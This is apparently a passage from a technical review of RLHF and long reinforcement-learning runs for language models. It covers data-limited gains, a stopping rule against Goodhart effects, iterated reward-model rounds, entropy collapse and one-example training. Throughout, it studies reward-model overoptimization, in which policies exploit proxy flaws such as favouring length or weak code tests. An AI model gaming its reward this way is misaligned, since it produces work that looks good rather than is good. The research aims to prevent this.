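Even when the reward model doesn't badly overrate any answers, the number of comparisons limits how much a policy can learn. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the policy's gain that depends on the KL budget and the size of the preference dataset.

Their model contains a large stock of possible answers, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The preference dataset consists of M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without any knowledge of their rewards or of the prompts to come. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards either. If the trained policy stays within K nats of the starting policy, then

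$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two separate limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from KL. Let R be the reward of the chosen answer and μ the average reward. A general inequality relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. For any positive number t, it gives

$$t \cdot \text{gain} \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

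where the subscript 0 refers to the starting policy. The second step holds because that policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward it gets is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. Dividing by t limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about the others, so their expected reward is still μ. On average, at most 2pM of the answers in the dataset are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. Let Z now stand for how far that best answer is above μ, or for 0 if none of them is above it. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so

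$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This bound has the same form as the first, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t completes the proof. Noisy labels do not change the bound, because this half of the proof depends only on which answers appear in the dataset.

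If p is 0.01 and M is 33,000, then 2pM is 660, and log 661 is about 6.5. A larger KL budget therefore raises the limit on the gain only until the budget reaches about 6.5 nats. After that, only more data can raise the limit.

| Comparisons, M | Useful KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 6.5 | 3.60σ |
| 66,000 | 7.2 | 3.79σ |
| 330,000 | 8.8 | 4.19σ |
| 3,300,000 | 11.1 | 4.71σ |

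Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats to the useful KL budget and 5% to the largest possible gain. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, 0.7 nats allows only about 5% more steps. Developers should therefore not expect twice as many comparisons to support a run twice as long.

The figure of 6.5 nats is much less certain. It depends on p, the extent to which comparisons made for one prompt help with another, and nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset. The useful budget would be 4.2 nats if p were 0.001 and 8.8 nats if p were 0.1.

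The 6.5-nat figure also depends on the policy using KL efficiently. Best-of-n sampling reaches 6.5 nats at about n = 1,800. PPO is far less efficient, so a PPO run may still be improving well beyond 6.5 nats, but under the model's assumptions its total gain would still be below 3.6σ.

The gain may not come close to that limit. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset and reward model can achieve a gain that grows at the same general rate as the limit, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. In the example, p√(2M) is 2.6, and reaching 4 would take 80,000 comparisons. Their construction uses all M comparisons to fully rank about √(2M) answers. With 33,000 comparisons, that is 257 answers, fewer than three of which are relevant to a typical prompt.

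### Testing the effect of more comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained each reward model for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to increase the number. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

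The peak gold score was close to linear in √(log M). With noiseless labels, a linear fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R² of 0.970 to 0.992). When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, R² was still 0.947 to 0.963. A linear fit in M explained only about half of the variation, and a linear fit in √M explained 72% to 80%.

The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit used ten reward models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies, however, the results with noiseless labels favoured the square root.

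The researchers also repeated the test with policy tilting, which reweights a stored set of answers to make those with high proxy scores exponentially more likely. This approximates the best policy for a given KL penalty, and the results were similar. But they did not train a policy with PPO, which can reach answers that a fixed sample from the starting model would almost never contain. They compared the peak gold score with the amount of data, but did not test whether the best KL budget grows with log M, as it should under their theory.

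Real rewards also differ from the theoretical model in other ways. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted for four prompts were not exactly normally distributed, and similar answers presumably have similar rewards rather than independent ones. If so, a reward model can learn about answers missing from its dataset, which the proof assumes is impossible.

The formula is also an upper limit, so it predicts where gains must end but not whether quality then falls, or how steeply. In the idealized construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected reward given the data, so an answer nobody has compared scores exactly μ. A policy that maximizes this proxy should not get worse as its KL budget grows. A trained neural network, however, will score some unfamiliar answers far too high.

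### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to predict when true reward could begin to fall. They study environments with a limited number of states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces in many dimensions.

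In this space, a reward function is a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward directions are separated by an angle. If training starts inside the solid and always moves in the way that raises the proxy fastest, it at first moves straight along the proxy's direction. True reward rises too if the angle is less than 90 degrees.

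Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, which no policy can cross, and turns to follow it. The proxy still rises in the new direction, but the true reward may now fall because this direction is further from the original one. The path turns again at every new face, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the way. The smaller this gain, the greater the risk that the true reward is falling.

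The stopping rule follows from this. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop before the first move for which

$$\frac{\text{increase in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{the fastest possible rate}$$

If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. With a limit of 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls below 17% of its maximum, and with a limit of 60 degrees it must stop at 87%. No true reward within the angle can fall before the stopping point, but at least one would fall if training continued. The policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along the path.

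The guarantee requires an upper bound on the angle. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may stop training too late, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. Overestimating it is safe but stops training earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

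They tested the rule in grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment.

The rule gives up some reward because it guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, so it stops training while most of those rewards would still be rising. In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could not help. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In the random environments, the median loss was about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the 10% average loss. The method therefore suits tasks in which a decline would be much worse than a missed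 improvement.

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues would be difficult to apply to a language model. If a whole answer counts as one action, the point that describes a policy has a coordinate for every possible answer to every prompt. They note that sampling can approximate such points, but that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. Replacing their distance with the square root of KL would be easier, but the guarantee would no longer hold. In the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising at a roughly constant rate with the square root of KL even after the gold score had peaked, so a rule that waits for that rate to drop might never have stopped the runs.

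## Experiments that renew the reward model between rounds

A new round can correct flaws in the reward model, whereas a stopping rule only limits the damage they cause. The new round helps because people compare answers from the current policy, which are unlike those in the old reward model's training data.

In the earlier example, the reward model always favours longer answers, although quality falls beyond 300 words, so more RL steps would make the policy write ever longer answers. If the developers stopped when answers reached about 500 words and asked people to compare some of them, people would prefer a 450-word answer to a 500-word one about 62% of the time. A reward model retrained on enough of these comparisons would stop rewarding extra length.

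### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's researchers tried renewing the reward model between rounds in 2022, with crowdworkers and models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Good answers were rare in the training data, and two good answers are hard to tell apart. But training moves the policy towards these high-scoring answers.

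The researchers collected comparisons for helpfulness in three stages, each with better answers than the one before. The final column gives the accuracy of their last reward model on held-out comparisons from each stage.

| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A model without reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several answers (usually 16) from that model, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
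| RL policies, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Each week they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then trained a new policy from the original starting model. They worried that reinforcement learning would make the answers too uniform. If a policy always wrote exactly 500 words, comparing its answers wouldn't show which lengths people prefer. They therefore had crowdworkers talk to several policies from different rounds and points in training.

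Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to models trained without the third stage. But the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings, one using 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the amount of data cannot explain the improvement.

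This test does not isolate the effect of the RL policies' answers, because a third of the mixed data came from the second stage. The researchers also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would by itself make the later comparisons better.

In the paper's test with split preference data, where each half held roughly 70,000 comparisons, the scores from the two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did. This is not a general limit on how long a single reward model can be used, since the answers were at most 32 tokens long and larger reward models were more robust. The scores can also diverge before quality peaks, because the second model's score may still be rising, but more slowly.

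Even with fresh comparisons, crowdworkers' preference for the final policy rose less during training than the reward model predicted. A significant part of this gap came from the prompts. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing.

New comparisons also have to include the kind of answer the policy should learn. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve, so no single number of steps would have suited both. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained few sophisticated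 replies to harmful requests. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied them. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

### Four rounds with a gold model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

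In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The researchers trained a proxy on these comparisons for five epochs, then ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps with a very light KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001). Every 300 steps, they had the policy answer 2,000 unseen instructions and scored the answers with the gold model. They ran all but one configuration with eight random seeds.

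As in the runs by Coste and colleagues, it is unclear whether a step means one update or one batch of 256 answers. A round therefore used either about 48,000 answers or about 1.5 million. The smaller number is more likely, because all four rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU.

A developer who runs several rounds has to decide what to carry over from one to the next. Wolf and colleagues tested three such choices:

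| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The latest round's; a sample from every round, with the total held constant; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the average or lowest score from all the reward models so far; one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with the 70-million-parameter proxies; with the larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling |
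| Starting policy | The SFT model; the latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own starting point | The SFT model was the most robust |

In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive scores even at high KL, regardless of which comparisons the researchers had used.

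Pooling gives the reward model more data, which reduces overoptimization even within a single round. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 in the first. But the other two options also prevented the collapse without ever using more than 1,000 comparisons, so comparing newer answers helped even without more data. For the option that used only the latest comparisons, this result rests on four seeds.

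Pooling comparisons from all rounds probably also suits a policy that restarts, because its answers at first resemble the ordinary ones in the first round's data and later resemble those of the optimized policies. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons has little information about the answers at the start of the run.

The improvement became small after three rounds, and every option still showed some overoptimization after four. Part of this overoptimization is not visible in average scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the difference between the distributions shrank at first, then grew again at high KL.

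The collapse in the first round makes later rounds look more useful than they would be to a developer who stops in time. Ending the first run well before 200 nats would have avoided the collapse without any new comparisons. For that developer, the benefit of another round is the higher gold score at moderate KL.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Because the policy restarts each round, additional rounds do not lengthen the final policy's training. Four rounds take 24,000 PPO steps in total, but the final policy is trained for only 6,000 of them. The other 18,000 affect the final policy only through the comparisons they made possible.

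In these experiments, a policy that continued from its predecessor kept the effects of all 24,000 training steps, including the damage from overoptimization. It overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same method of sampling comparisons. According to Wolf and colleagues, the continued policy failed because so much optimization had made its answers too similar for further training to improve them.

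The compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the parameters at the start and end of the previous round. With equal weights, a parameter that began a round at 1.0 and ended it at 3.0 would begin the next one at 2.0. This method improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. It worked better with the larger reward model, and the researchers suspect that it could match or overtake restarting after more rounds. Restarting discards useful learning, so every policy has to make all its progress within a single run.

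These experiments were a hard test of continuing from the previous round's policy, because every policy trained for the full 6,000 steps, even after its gold score had started to fall, and the next one had to start from there. Restoring the best checkpoint from each round might give a different result. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters more when the policy does not restart.

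Continuing can work when the reward model changes much more often. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human raters. They compared several schedules, each with up to 200,000 comparisons:

- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the answers for comparison, and the researchers train one reward model and one policy.
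- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, they train a new reward model on all the data so far and a new policy from the SFT model. The new policy writes the next answers.
- **Online:** after every 64 comparisons, they adjust the existing reward model and make two updates to the existing policy.

The periodic and online schedules both beat the offline one. The best method was an online version that also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and requested comparisons where it was greatest. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training with 200,000. At a million comparisons, the researchers expect it to need a thousandth as many as offline training, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data. The same simulated rater supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the reduction could be smaller with human raters.

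Earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then got drastically worse, even though the reward model was renewed frequently with new comparisons. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but a small change to the update worked better. In the original version, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer in its pair, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating the other, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both. Adding 0.05, for example, makes them +0.25 and −0.15.

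With this addition, the policy no longer collapsed. It may have collapsed before because lowering the probability of a poor answer raises the probability of everything else, including garbled text the policy has never written. The addition makes training favour answers the policy already writes.

The online policy made only two updates before the reward model changed, compared with 6,000 steps in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, so new comparisons could correct an error in the reward model before the policy had exploited it for long. The two studies also differ in model size, algorithm and amount of data, so they do not show how often a developer would need to update the reward model to continue training safely.

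### How many rounds pay

In theory, repeated rounds could settle on a reward model that stays the same after retraining, even though the policy has been optimized against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. With PPO, a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy, so the guarantee does not apply and the number of useful rounds has to be found by experiment.

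Several of these experiments use DPO. In each round, the latest policy writes new pairs of answers, a person or a model picks the better one, and DPO trains the policy on the results. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO won 28.7% of comparisons with GPT-4.1-nano after two rounds but only 23.4% after three. Having DPO measure the policy's movement from an average of earlier models avoided this decline, giving a third-round win rate of 31.6%. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each earlier model, reached 38.8%.

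*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) trained a speech-synthesis model on human judgements of 200 new pairs of recordings each round, without reusing earlier ones. Listeners' ratings peaked in the second round, at a level equivalent to preferring the new model to the original about 56% of the time. The researchers suspect that later rounds added little because the better and worse recordings in each pair had become too similar.

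More rounds can also do harm that the main score doesn't reflect. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO for a model that reconstructs text from another model's internal activations. The reconstructions improved greatly in the first few rounds and only slowly after that, while repetition within the outputs kept increasing. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by its validation results instead of taking the last one. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), which trains models to absorb new information from text, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell in one variant from 82 after two rounds to 5 after four, while accuracy hardly changed (35.4% and 36.5%).

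Some evidence from DPO also favours restarting. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a personality trait such as misanthropy grows stronger when a 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly trains on its own answers. The trait did not grow stronger in the DPO runs that restarted from the initial model each time. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also restarted a 7-billion-parameter policy in each of three rounds and retrained the preference model on all the data so far, which gave better results than offline training. Restarting the policy and retraining on all the data also worked best for Wolf and colleagues, at a much smaller scale.

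*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest series of rounds with real users, in which Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The work ran from January 2024 to September 2025 and used reward models with 70 billion parameters and a stream of new conversations and comparisons. Eight versions came after the public launch. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased both the breadth and the depth of user engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

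This is compatible with the flattening after three rounds, because Wolf and colleagues kept the source of instructions and the gold model the same, while conditions at Meta changed between rounds. Users brought new kinds of conversation, and the developers changed the annotators' questions when they saw new failures and added features such as image generation. Nie and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a whole development cycle, in which a new reward model was only one part. Engagement is also a narrower goal than helpfulness, and a model can raise it without giving better answers. One version failed to improve on the baseline, so developers need to test every round before releasing it, even with fresh data.

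### Rounds without new human judgements

Collecting human comparisons every round is often too expensive for open projects. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a preference model once on public datasets and used it to label new answers in every round. Like extra RL steps, these rounds add no human judgements, so they will reinforce any bias in the preference model.

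*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO can beat offline DPO even when both have only the same fixed set of comparisons. The extra rounds cannot add information about people's preferences in that case. The paper suggests that part of the advantage comes from training a separate preference model, which offline DPO lacks. An improvement after a second round therefore may not have come from fresh feedback.

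Self-rewarding training uses no separate preference model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy squares each answer's old probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This makes the model more reliable if the first answer is correct, but otherwise it makes the model nearly certain of a mistake that nothing in the loop can correct.

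## Long reinforcement learning runs with automatically checked rewards

Reinforcement learning can go on much longer when a program checks the answers. Since 2025, researchers have trained reasoning models for 2,000 to 7,400 steps on problems with known answers, whereas InstructGPT's PPO run took 500 steps and Llama 2-Chat's took 200 to 400. These long runs are not RLHF, because their reward doesn't come from a model trained on human preferences, but the training procedure is much the same. Since that procedure can run for thousands of steps without ruining a model, the reward model is probably part of the reason RLHF runs are short.

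The comparison is loose because the tasks, models and batch sizes also differ. Automatic checks are imperfect too. Comparing a response with an answer key tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full reward, and a policy that writes code can exploit weak tests.

### Forecasting a run of 7,400 steps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, going over the same prompts for several epochs. They held out 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 steps. The pass rate R, the share of correct answers, followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computing C:

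$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the researchers' best recipe, B was about 2, which gives these shares of the total gain:

| Computing, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
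| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. The measured pass rates stayed close to the forecast. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

Unlike the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores, this one has no peak, so it could not have predicted a decline, but any decline would have appeared in the measurements. When to stop such a run therefore depends mainly on cost. Going from 4 to 8 times C_mid doubles the cost and adds about 4% of the gain.

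The ceiling depends on the recipe. The program that generates answers and the one that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to this mismatch. Calculating the last layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while three repeats of the best recipe differed by about 0.02. A run may therefore level off because of a fault in its set-up, even though the model could still learn more.

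Short trials can also lead to choosing the wrong recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, or using larger batches, slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance plateaued. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. So even with a checkable reward, held-out prompts from the training dataset are not enough to decide when to stop.

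*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually levels off too late for most projects to reach that stage, and that a straight line in log C fits the earlier part about as well. The table shows why the line fits, since each doubling up to twice C_mid adds 30 percentage points of the total gain, exactly as a straight line would. At four times C_mid, the line predicts 110% of the total gain and the S-curve predicts 94%. In the paper's tests, forecasts up to twice the computing used for the fit were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. A developer can therefore probably forecast the gain from the next doubling, but not the ceiling.

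### When extra steps stop helping

Nvidia's ProRL (2025) was an early test of prolonged training. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a KL penalty, controls on the randomness of the policy's answers, and resets.

A reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty then falls to zero and grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. This lets the policy keep moving a limited distance at a time instead of settling at a fixed distance from where it began. Resets suit a reward that stays accurate however far the policy moves. In RLHF, they would let the policy drift away from the answers that the reward model can judge.

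A second version of ProRL levelled off after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that checkpoint in two runs. One kept the original recipe, with 16 answers per prompt, and the other generated 512 answers per prompt and took fewer steps.

| Answers per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 3,000 steps | 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
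| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Liu and colleagues describe the run with 16 answers as stagnating and then getting worse. "Stagnating" fits better, because only the puzzle score fell noticeably and the code score was still rising. The advantage of 512 answers was small but statistically significant, averaging a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 results on individual problems with equal compute. The number of answers may not be the only cause, because the run with 512 answers also had a learning rate about 2.8 times higher, by the researchers' scaling rule.

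Larger groups should help late in a run, because the policy learns from a prompt only if its answers to that prompt get different scores. The next table gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers.

| Policy's success rate on the prompt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 99% |
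| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 40% |

As the policy improves, more prompts move down this table and more of each step is wasted. The same figures apply to very hard prompts, with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 41% of the answers were usable with groups of 16 and 62% with groups of 512. Khatri and colleagues instead permanently dropped any prompt that the policy had answered correctly at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling.

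Small groups may also make the policy less likely to use rare correct methods. A correct method that the policy uses 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16 answers. When the program then raises the probability of the correct answers it did sample, it can lower the probability of the missing method. Liu and colleagues prove, for a single simplified update, that this effect shrinks as the group grows. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a later science and mathematics model trained in a prolonged stage, then in a stage with larger groups.

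Step counts understate how much larger these runs are than InstructGPT's. The 225 extra steps in the first continuation used about 4.4 million sampled answers, 17 times as many as InstructGPT's entire PPO run.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 1.4 nats if four tokens are equally likely. In many runs it falls close to zero early, which researchers call entropy collapse. The policy then gives nearly the same answer every time it sees a given prompt, so the score differences that drive the updates disappear.

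Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures were above 93%. In runs without measures to preserve entropy, the validation score R and the entropy H fitted the formula

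$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy runs out, H is 0 and the score can rise no further than b − a. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.65 and entropy starts at 0.6 (illustrative values). The score then starts at 0.29 and has a ceiling of 0.45. By the time entropy has fallen to 0.1, the score is 0.43 and the policy has made 87% of its possible gain.

The researchers fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200. Their predictions were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the fitted curve.

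Cui and colleagues also derive why entropy falls. For one version of the policy gradient, the change in entropy from one update is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of choosing a, A(a) is its advantage and Cov is the covariance. If the choices that the policy already prefers are also the ones that earn more reward, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare choice has the opposite effect. In their experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout, because a model's confident answers are more often right.

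A few tokens had covariances hundreds of times the average, and the two remedies act only on those. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. The table compares both with GRPO alone and with clip-higher, an earlier remedy that raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The 1.2 limit mostly holds back rare tokens, because it applies to a token with a probability of 1% once that rises to 1.2%, but never to one at 90%, which would have to rise above 100%.

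| Method | Average score, 7B model | Average score, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Older remedies for entropy collapse did worse. An entropy bonus had little effect at small coefficients, kept entropy stable at 0.005 but did not beat the other methods, and made entropy explode at 0.01. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered performance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting the two clipping limits separately can prevent collapse.

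Later work disputes how much entropy explains. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that an unreasonable assumption distorts the estimate of entropy change that Cui and colleagues use. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that other researchers improved performance by deliberately lowering entropy, so the link between entropy and performance may not be causal. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The best method solved 77.2%, and the ranking of the methods did not follow their entropy.

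These results mainly limit where the formula applies, since Cui and colleagues claim it only for runs that don't intervene to control entropy. They also found no relation between performance and the entropy level their own methods maintained. Low entropy does seem to have other drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy collapse to a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

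A long run can collapse even when the training method preserves entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every answer failed, most groups had identical scores and gave the policy almost no training signal to recover with. Developers who train for thousands of steps therefore need to save checkpoints, even when the reward is accurate.

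### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on one mathematics problem. Each step used 128 copies of the prompt, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

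Another problem that worked well as the only training example involves finding the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, but the correct value is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in only 6%, so training taught it a slightly wrong answer. The improvement on other problems evidently did not come from learning that answer.

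The model got nearly every attempt at the sail problem right before step 100, but its average benchmark score rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the problem that produced the 35.7% average, the score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. One reason may be that rare mistakes still provide a training signal. If 1% of answers are wrong, about 10 of the 128 groups in a step contain both right and wrong answers. Training also included a small entropy bonus, which kept the answers varied and improved the results.

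When the model trained on the sail problem, it overfit only after about 1,400 steps, by which point it had written 1.4 million answers to it. Its reasoning on that problem turned into gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct solution, but on test problems its reasoning stayed readable and its scores stayed high.

In SFT on one example, the model could memorize the single written answer, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes 1,024 new solutions at each step and earns the reward for any that reach the accepted answer. Kopiczko and colleagues did not test SFT on a single example, but one of their models had already become much worse with 400.

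Much of the gain probably came from fixing the format of the answers. Training with only the entropy bonus, and no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points for the full method. Wang and colleagues found that format also explains much of the gain from the larger training set. Their method needs a model that can already solve the problem some of the time. The model rarely earned any reward on the two problems that gave little benefit.

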